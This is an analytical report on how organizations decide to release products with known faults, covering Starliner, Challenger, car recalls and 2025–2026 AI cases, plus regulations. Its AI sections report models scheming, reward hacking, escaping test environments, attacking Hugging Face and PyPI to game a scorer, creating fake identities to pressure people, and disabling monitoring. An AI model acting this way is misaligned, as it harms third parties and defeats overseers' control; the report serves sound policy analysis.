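NASA accepted one known risk and declined another during one flight of Starliner, Boeing's capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. In May 2024, after a rocket valve problem postponed the first crewed launch, engineers found a small helium leak in the capsule's propulsion system and traced it to a seal about the size of a shirt button.

NASA and Boeing spent several weeks on the leak and decided to fly without replacing the seal. A Boeing manager told reporters that the capsule could tolerate even a missing seal, SpaceNews reports. None of the other thrusters leaked in tests, so NASA concluded that the defect was isolated. The review also found a separate design weakness that could, in rare circumstances, have left the crew unable to return to Earth, and engineers devised a workaround. This looks like a careful acceptance of a known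 fault, because the teams had estimated the worst case and explained their reasoning in public before the launch.

But they were wrong about the other seals. Seven of the eight helium manifolds in that part of the capsule leaked during the mission, according to SpaceQ (2026). The most likely cause was that the seal material could not withstand one of the propellants, which would affect every seal of that type.

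The thrusters caused more serious trouble. Five failed as Starliner approached the station on June 6, and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement. The crew and controllers recovered four and docked. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights, and tests before 2019 had shown that they might exceed their approved temperature limits. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, NASA's investigators later found that the agency had accepted the risk without solving the heat problem. Jared Isaacman, who now heads NASA, said that people investigating the earlier flights had often stopped before they found the cause and accepted a failure as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA had treated the O-rings in much the same way.

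After weeks of tests in orbit and on the ground, NASA decided to bring Starliner home empty. It landed safely in September 2024, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March, more than nine months after leaving for a mission of about a week. Another thruster failed during Starliner's descent. If its one remaining backup had failed too, anyone on board would have died. The safe landing means the astronauts would probably have survived the trip, but it doesn't make the decision wrong, since NASA had good reason to doubt the thrusters.

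Circumstances changed between the two decisions. Before the launch, the thruster problem was a concern from old test data, and resolving it would have further delayed a program that was already years late. By August, five thrusters had failed publicly, the astronauts were safe on the station, and another company could bring them home. NASA was also the customer, so the decision did not rest with the firm that had built the capsule.

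NASA still faced strong pressure to continue with Boeing's Starliner. In February 2026, it acknowledged that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions, especially during and just after the mission. It classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. As of September 2026, NASA planned to fly Starliner without a crew around the end of the year and did not expect to put astronauts on it before 2028 (Wall, 2026, *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*).

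### Who has to prove what

During the debate over Starliner's return, some NASA staff felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Space Review reports that staff who disagreed with the optimists compared this to "pushing a rock uphill". The Challenger engineers had been in the same position, with a worrying pattern and a plausible explanation but too little data to persuade the managers.

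This burden of proof decides the outcome whenever the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose engineers can say only that the chance of a fatal failure is between 0.1% and 10%. On the same evidence, the launch goes ahead if the rule is to launch unless someone proves the danger is real, but not if the rule is to wait unless someone proves the risk is below 1%. Under the stricter rule, people go without a useful product while engineers rule out rare failures, which takes a very long time.

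Release decisions about AI models often involve inconclusive evidence, such as Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra. Those results proved neither alignment nor misalignment, so whether they allowed a release would have depended on whether the developer required proof of alignment to release the model or proof of misalignment to stop.

Nobody can prove that a product is safe or unsafe if the evidence is scattered. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on a US patient safety site, reports that Vaughan found knowledge about the shuttle spread among separate groups that tended to be secretive. At General Motors, investigators did not know that an engineer had changed the ignition switch. NASA's investigators found that selective data sharing in the Starliner program had deepened mistrust between the agency and Boeing.

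### Competition and deadlines

Competition has more statistical support than the other organizational causes. Vaughan notes that studies comparing many organizations, mostly companies, have consistently found more lawbreaking where competition and economic strain are greater. She accepts the correlation but objects that it doesn't show what managers were thinking. Most lawbreaking also doesn't involve releasing a faulty product, so the studies are only indirect evidence about release decisions.

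The software surveys described earlier offer more direct evidence about those decisions, since many respondents blamed deadlines for the release of vulnerable code. Deadlines can also wear people down. In the five years before Starliner's first crewed flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a scheduled launch. Isaacman blamed "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Central Florida Public Media (2026).

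A competitor can raise the cost of delaying a release, because customers may not wait. Some AI developers' safety policies let them reconsider their safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model first. Competition also affects how quickly companies fix flaws after release. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws that different numbers of software makers shared. It found that the presence of other affected companies, even those in different markets, influenced how long a maker took to issue a patch. The study did not measure whether makers knew about the flaws when they released their products.

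## When have AI developers held back?

AI developers have held back several times, mostly by delaying or restricting a model rather than cancelling it. They usually did so because the model could do something dangerous, such as hack well-protected systems, or had already attacked someone. Developers have less often stopped over an alignment problem that their own tests revealed, and those stops have been short. Anthropic has rolled back its written promise to pause training, and OpenAI's safety framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model first.

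### Two Claude models that Anthropic kept back

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it or use it internally. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 reports that the early version schemed and deceived at high rates when this helped it reach a goal. It tried to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed. Anthropic continued training the model, said it had fixed the underlying fault, and released a later version that May.

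Apollo's advice is a rare public example of an outside tester objecting to a model before release because of misalignment. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would give up a product, because developers release few of the intermediate versions they make and Anthropic may never have planned to sell this one. Anthropic could also still correct the fault, since training was under way.

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, generally available. The model was finished, but Anthropic was concerned mainly about its skill at exploiting software flaws, not its alignment. Selected organizations could still use it to find and fix such flaws.

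About two months later, Anthropic released the newer Claude Fable 5 to the public with blocks on risky requests. An Anthropic executive said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The public therefore waited only briefly for a model of that generation, though Anthropic continued to restrict the model's hacking abilities.

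### Corrections during training

The clearest cases of a developer acting on its own evidence of misalignment happened during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two. Both involve reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the rewards it receives. Sometimes the model earns the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

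In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version without these habits.

By spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its real reasons. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system that runs them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults and reinstated them only after repairing them. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms,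 which left flawed tasks in use longer.

An experiment suggests these repairs mattered. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

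The February decision shows that a developer will discard some work over an alignment problem before anyone is hurt. But discarding three days of training is a much smaller loss than discarding a finished product. Anthropic also published its account in late August, when it was being criticized for attacks by its models and had good reason to publicize its earlier caution.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

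In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, without the safeguards it uses in public products. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, which led the effort. Some of the problems may have been unsolvable, and OpenAI had given the agents a great deal of computing power to work on them.

The agents turned an OpenAI file-sharing system into a message board, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation by three outside researchers, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and about 700 had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents could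 already produce answers without solving the problems properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

The attack peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. It later admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

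OpenAI knew that its models sometimes cheated to earn rewards, but it does not seem to have known that they would attack another company to do so. A policy of pausing when a serious problem appears would not have helped that week, because the researchers running the test had not noticed the problem.

### Claude models attack real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking exercises, and it later found a fourth. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

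In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

On August 4, AISI, the UK's testing institute, reported a separate case from its own work. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure people into approving it. AISI said no harm resulted. AISI replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

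Anthropic had found milder recklessness in Mythos 5 before release but judged the risk low. It now says that its checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, and that the incidents changed its view of how much harm these known problems can do. All four of its own incidents happened in evaluations that it regularly runs before release, so some of the evidence may already have been in its records when it released the models.

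Newer models still show the weakness, but less often. In a simulation based on the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic argues that such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that Fable 5's hacking filters would have blocked the three main incidents.

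### What the two companies paused

Both companies then stopped part of their work. They kept selling their existing products and continued much of their research.

| What stopped | Trigger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use internet-connected tools | The break-in | OpenAI soon restored a limited version, then reviewed the rest case by case |
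| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Mainly the break-in | Restarted after two weeks, at first on a smaller scale |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The break-in and Astra's test results | Restarted on August 28 |
| OpenAI: work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra's test results | Restarted as each piece of work met the rules; much was still on hold on August 18 |
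| Anthropic: hacking evaluations of unreleased models | The Claude incidents | Restarted by August 31 |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | The Claude incidents | Most training restarted after several weeks; some tasks were still on hold on August 31 |

OpenAI acted on a test result on August 7, before Astra had harmed anyone. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that its new security controls did not yet cover. The company did hold back, but in response to a test of Astra's capabilities rather than its alignment.

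The reason for the two-week training pause is less clear. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). But it later wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to secure its research systems. The break-in therefore looks like the main cause, and Astra's results seem to have added to the urgency. The pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any part of AI development over safety.

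OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause caused "great cost and delays" to research and estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Staff are expected to stop an activity if the monitoring raises an alarm about a serious violation and they can't rule out the violation within 30 minutes.

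Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic withdrew a model that had taken part in an attack. Customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol at the end of August, and Anthropic's partners still had access to Mythos 5. OpenAI has a reasonable defense for Sol, because the agents ran without the public version's safeguards. It believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in, though it reached that view by testing them afterwards on an attack it already understood.

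### OpenAI restarts the run it had held back

On August 18, OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold while it trained at a smaller scale, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on August 28. If the hold began when OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the break-in, it lasted at most about five and a half weeks.

The run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold did not stop OpenAI from launching the first version on September 3. OpenAI said it restarted the run once new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not say which evidence of alignment had persuaded it, so outsiders can't tell whether the run passed a demanding test or OpenAI had only finished the security work. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

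Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the company's pause a positive sign. In her view, companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than wait for a fixed period. By that measure, the ten days between the pause's announcement and its end don't show on their own whether it was long enough. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left OpenAI if it hadn't paused. Restraint can therefore serve a company's interests as well as the public's, especially when the company depends on a few hundred people with rare skills.

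### Anthropic reveals its own pause

On August 14, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. On August 31, it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. Axios's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* contrasts the pause with the company's earlier position.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can suspend its riskiest training tasks without stopping work on a whole model. But Anthropic had probably begun these pauses by the time it made the first statement, and nobody outside the company could have known. Developers may therefore hold back more often than the public record shows. Outsiders also can't check whether a pause happened, how long it lasted or what ended it.

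Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and cofounder of an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the two companies' pauses as a first step. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), he said the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A written commitment is supposed to make pacing predictable by stating in advance what will make the developer stop.

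### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more powerful models if their abilities outran its safety measures. It rolled back that promise in version 3.0, published in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe".

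The argument has some force. Suppose a careful developer stops for a year and two less careful rivals don't. Customers move to the rivals, whose models soon become the most capable, and the careful developer has less money for safety research and less influence over rules. The world may then face the same dangerous models a few months later, with worse safeguards.

But any developer can make the same argument at any time. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would set a developer back, which happens mainly because rivals continue. If competition is a good enough reason not to stop, the promise will fail in the circumstances for which Anthropic wrote it. The argument is also weaker for short pauses than for long ones. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI suspended training for two weeks and still released Astra at the start of September.

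Anthropic has since complicated this criticism by pausing some training in the summer, although it had withdrawn its promise to do so. This suggests that it didn't need a written rule to hold back. But the pause followed attacks on real systems, and most of its work continued. It is not yet known whether Anthropic would stop training an entire model because of a worrying test result while its rivals kept going. Its proposed solution is a verifiable system under which the whole industry would slow down together.

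### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with "high" or "critical" capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

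In a hypothetical example, OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 80%. The last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 81%. The condition about overall risk is stricter, because a second poorly protected model gives criminals another tool. But OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition is met, and it could argue that its model adds little risk because criminals already have what they need from the rival.

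The clause is narrower than Anthropic's reasoning because it requires an actual release by a rival and a public announcement. OpenAI did not invoke it in its August and September announcements about Astra. The clause still makes OpenAI's minimum standard depend on how its least careful capable rival behaves.

A different part of the framework applied to Astra, OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. On a lenient reading it complied, because the framework asks it only to specify the safeguards, and it announced new ones on the same day as the test result. Anyone who expected all work on Astra to stop would say that OpenAI only partly kept its promise.

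OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the critical level, but it did not do so. It announced a rewrite on August 18, 11 days after saying that Astra might be critical, and then approved Astra's release under the existing version. It had apparently not published the new version by mid-November, when it described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

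OpenAI has good reasons to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios, most of the document dates from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical, and OpenAI says its new approach will go further than the old one. But if a company can rewrite its limits as it reaches them, those limits are more a statement of its current intentions than a binding promise. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already complained in 2025 that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. The blog still considered it clearly better than the version it replaced.

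Promises also depend on the staff who apply them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Several senior safety staff left the company around the same time.

### Scoring the promises

Researchers have tried to measure how strong these promises are and how well companies keep them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework combining the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. One of the most common gaps was not stating which capabilities would make the company pause development.

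A low score doesn't prove that a company is careless, because the criteria come from older industries with decades of accident data, and a young industry would struggle to meet some of them. The lack of thresholds for pausing is a more serious weakness, because without them nobody can say that a company should have stopped and didn't.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their voluntary commitments to the US government. The companies made these eight commitments in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as outside testing and security. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on this measure.

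These scores measure public evidence, so a company that protects its models well but says nothing about it gets no credit. That probably affects the security score most, since companies have good reason not to describe their defenses in detail. None of the eight commitments required a company to stop developing or releasing a model, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a company had held back.

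### The AI cases by outcome

The table lists the main cases from this section and from the account of models released with known alignment problems. The GPT-4o update appears twice because OpenAI released it and then withdrew it.

| Outcome | Case | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Released unchanged | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI went ahead although some testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off |
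| Released with safeguards | Bing's chatbot, February 2023 | Microsoft had tried to stop disturbing replies, with partial success |
| Released with safeguards | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic blocked risky requests but described no specific fix for destructive actions |
| Limited | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners because it lacked some of Fable 5's blocks |
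| Delayed, then limited | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI slowed its development, added monitoring and restricted its most advanced hacking abilities |
| Delayed | OpenAI's largest planned training run, summer 2026 | OpenAI held it until August 28 |
| Withheld | Early version of Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Anthropic trained it further after Apollo's warning and released a later version |
| Withheld | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic kept it from the general public because of its hacking abilities |
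| Withdrawn | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI restored the previous version within days |

These cases can't be used to estimate a release rate because they aren't a random sample. All but one come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the record may be incomplete even for these two companies. Anthropic decided to discard three days of training in February, but this became widely known only when the company described it six months later.

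## Do outside rules change the decision to release?

Outside rules can change the decision to release, but most of the evidence concerns recalls of products already on sale. A badly designed rule can also lead firms to hide a fault or avoid looking for it. AI laws in California and New York require disclosure but don't let officials stop a release. The EU can order a developer to withdraw a model, and in June 2026 the US government used export controls to take two Claude models off the market for almost three weeks.

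### Four kinds of rule

When a product needs approval before sale, as high-risk medical devices do, a known fault can block it until the maker fixes the fault or justifies it to a regulator. Under such a rule, inconclusive evidence counts against release. A firm can get around the rule by misleading the regulator, as Guidant did about its defibrillator, or by choosing an easier route to market. It is hard to show how much approval changes behavior, because the public rarely learns about products that makers repaired or dropped to satisfy a regulator.

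A duty to report lets the maker keep selling but makes it illegal to stay silent about a defect. US car makers have five days to report, but the deadline starts only when the company decides that a defect exists, so a company can delay reporting by not reaching a conclusion. Regulators sometimes punish delay. Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA Fines Ford $165M, Orders Overhaul of its Process for Issuing Recalls* describes a penalty over faulty rearview cameras in more than 620,000 vehicles. NHTSA said that Ford had recalled the cars too slowly, supplied inaccurate or incomplete information and failed to file required reports, which Ford disputes. The penalty comes to about $265 per vehicle, enough to affect a manager's calculation, but one fine doesn't show that other companies now report sooner.

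The power to order a withdrawal works mostly as a threat, and the FDA has hardly ever ordered one. Evidence on whether the threat works is mixed. *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020) cites a 2019 study by Colak and Bray, which found that car makers start recalls to avoid consumer complaints rather than government orders. Yet recalls influenced by NHTSA covered half of the vehicles and equipment recalled in 2025, so pressure may matter more when a recall is large and expensive. A firm can resist by withholding data the regulator needs to prove its case.

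Liability makes a firm bear more of the damage it causes, but it has less effect on a firm that is too small to pay or expects that victims will never trace the cause. New EU liability rules will apply to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) explains that a maker that can still update its product may be liable if it fails to supply a security update. This makes it riskier to sell a product first and fix it later, but the rules are too new to have shown any effect.

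### Which penalties shorten a delay

Mao, Dong and Lee modeled a profit-maximizing manufacturer that has noticed a possible defect in *Before It's Too Late*. The firm first decides how much effort to put into investigating the defect, and more effort brings an earlier answer. If the defect turns out to be serious, the firm then chooses when to recall the product. In the model, sales start slowly, speed up as early buyers influence others, and fall once most interested people have bought. News of a recall deters future buyers, so a recall early in a product's life endangers more sales.

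A firm has the most reason to delay a recall when it notices the defect early, when publicity would hurt sales badly, and when its profit on each unit is high compared with the cost of recalling it. Suppose a car maker earns $3,000 per car and a repair costs $150. A recall now would lose it 20,000 future sales, or $60 million in profit. If it waits a year, it loses only 5,000 sales, or $15 million, but it sells another 100,000 faulty cars that will cost $15 million to repair. Waiting saves it $30 million, not counting the cost of injuries.

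A penalty that grows with the delay leads the firm to recall sooner, and a steeper penalty has a stronger effect. In the example, a fine of more than $30 million for a year's delay would make an immediate recall cheaper than waiting. But if the regulator counts the delay only from the end of the investigation, the firm can avoid the fine by claiming to investigate for the whole year.

Two remedies follow from the model. The first is to penalize the firm for prolonging the investigation as well as for delaying the recall afterwards. The regulator has to balance the two penalties, or the firm will switch to whichever delay is penalized less. The second is a large fixed penalty for proven concealment, such as hiding reports or secretly changing a design. For that, the regulator needs evidence of deceit but doesn't need to know the exact day the firm understood the defect. General Motors' new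 ignition switch, which kept the old part number, is the sort of evidence it might use.

Car sales data support the model's assumption about early recalls. In *Product Recall Delay and Product Cycle*, an earlier version of the work, Dong, Lee and Mao (2018) found that only recalls early in a car model's life significantly affected its later sales. The data covered 529 car models sold in the US between January 2012 and August 2015, according to Lin's *A Summary to the Paper "Product Recall Delay and Product Cycle"* (2023). The researchers compared how a car model's sales changed after a recall with sales of other models in the same months. An early recall may also indicate a worse car, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

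The evidence that large penalties work is mostly anecdotal. Toyota paid $17.35 million for a late recall over unintended acceleration, and in 2014 it paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge of hiding safety defects. Other car makers then investigated faster and recalled more readily. But the General Motors scandal broke in the same year, so it is hard to tell which event changed their behavior.

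There is firmer evidence that money affects timing. *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing* (Xie, 2021) found that car makers delayed large recalls when they had debt to refinance. This is better evidence of deliberate delay than a long investigation is, because a loan coming due doesn't make a fault take longer to diagnose. The paper also found that NHTSA did not time its investigations around the companies' debts.

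### When rules discourage testing

In *Before It's Too Late*, a firm that would consider delaying a recall puts less effort into investigating a defect, and even less when the defect seems likely to require a recall. Such a firm gains from investigating mainly if the defect proves minor, so it prefers to put off finding out when it expects bad news.

A law that punishes only firms that knew of a fault can discourage testing before release. In a hypothetical example, a safety test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a fault that costs $50 million to fix, so testing costs $6 million on average, including any fix. Under such a law, a firm that skips the test pays nothing. If the firm had to pay $100 million for the fault whether or not it knew, skipping the test would cost $10 million on average, so the firm would test.

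Polinsky and Shavell (2012) reached a similar result in a model of disclosure. Firms that must disclose what they learn about a product's risks may choose to learn less, unless they are liable for harm regardless of fault. The argument has limits for AI because developers also test models to improve them and to satisfy customers, especially cautious businesses. The incentive to avoid testing is probably strongest for tests with no commercial use, such as a search for rare deception. A rule that requires specified tests, or lets outsiders run them, weakens that incentive.

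Publicizing investigations can also discourage companies from reporting defects. Cho and colleagues modeled a carmaker that receives an unreliable sign of a defect and decides whether to tell the regulator. The US regulator announces an investigation when it opens one, while the UK regulator tells the public only if it finds a defect. In the model, both policies give the carmaker a reason to hide a defect that probably exists but would do only moderate harm. Only the US policy also gives it a reason to hide a defect that may not exist but could do serious harm, because the announcement would cut sales even if the car turned out to be safe.

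Cho and colleagues suggest keeping investigations of potentially serious defects confidential, or announcing only those that pass a first review. They note that the best-known cover-ups came to light in the US, not the UK, but this is weak support because US prosecutors may uncover more of them. Confidentiality also leaves people driving cars that the regulator suspects are dangerous. California made a similar choice for AI when it exempted developers' incident reports from public records requests.

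### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes close to banning the release of products with known security faults. It requires makers of software and connected devices to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", based on a risk assessment. Many of the organizations that admit in surveys to shipping vulnerable code would have to change their practices to sell in the EU.

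That requirement applies from December 11, 2027. A narrower reporting duty began on September 11, 2026, and also covers products already on the market. Once a maker knows attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, it must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix. A known flaw that nobody is exploiting does not trigger this duty.

A vulnerability is "exploitable" if an attacker could use it in practice, not just in a laboratory. The European Commission considers the maker to know of a vulnerability if it is listed in a public database, if a researcher has reported it privately, or if the maker's own tests have found it. The maker may take a limited time to check whether the report is right and applies to its product. A maker could still avoid discovering unpublished flaws, so the Act requires regular tests for as long as the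 maker supports the product, normally at least five years, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

The ban is less absolute than its wording suggests. Freshfields explains that a maker who finds a vulnerability shortly before launch may weigh the danger against the case for releasing on schedule. The maker might briefly delay a fix so that one update can repair several flaws. Cost, commercial strategy and the maker's appetite for risk are not sufficient reasons to leave a known vulnerability unfixed.

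The Act also has large exceptions. Cars and medical devices have their own rules, and most free open-source software is exempt. The main requirements don't apply to products sold before the 2027 date unless someone substantially modifies them. The Act usually doesn't cover software that runs only on the provider's computers, so a chatbot used through a web browser would probably fall outside it. If people install an AI coding tool, the Act could also cover the remote service that the tool depends on. Even then, the Act concerns weaknesses that an attacker can use, such as a model following instructions hidden in a web page, so it may not cover a model that deletes files without being told to.

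Under Article 54 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, national authorities must require the maker of a product that breaks the rules to correct, withdraw or recall it. They will still find it hard to establish what the maker knew and when. The new reporting platform does not record when a maker became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so that evidence stays in the maker's own files.

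### What AI laws require

| Rule | What a developer must do about a serious risk | Can an authority stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Summarize its assessment of catastrophic risk at release; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
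| EU code of practice, voluntary | Hold the model back, or restrict or withdraw it, if the risk is unacceptable by criteria the developer has set | Not under the code, but the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to order a withdrawal |

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a written promise to halt has some legal force. But the developer can still withdraw that promise by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

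The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's.

Of the three regimes, the EU code has the most demanding rules for developers that find a serious risk, which can include loss of control over a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. None of the three regimes required OpenAI to get an official's approval before it released GPT-6 Astra.

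### The June 2026 withdrawal

US government action led Anthropic to withdraw two models, although no law had been written for that purpose. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Department of Commerce used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

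The order came after Amazon researchers reported a possible jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is said to have discussed it with US officials. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that works only in limited circumstances. Anthropic argued that the method also worked on other public models, including GPT-5.5, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

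Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share. But if rival models had the same weakness, removing two models would have given little protection. The order was also unrelated to the destructive behavior that Anthropic had reported in its system card.

The models returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the order alongside a "voluntary framework", announced the same month, that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its newest products in an afternoon has good reason to agree to such requests, so the government can influence releases without formal power to approve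 them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He is suing under the state's unfair competition law and for public nuisance, which is conduct that harms the community. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 to the public.

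*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company had identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A court will have to judge that claim in hindsight, which makes almost any attack look foreseeable.

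The case could make developers more or less open. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. If such reports lead to penalties, other companies will have a reason not to write them. But if OpenAI loses because it told the public about far fewer incidents than it knew of, other companies will have a reason to disclose more.

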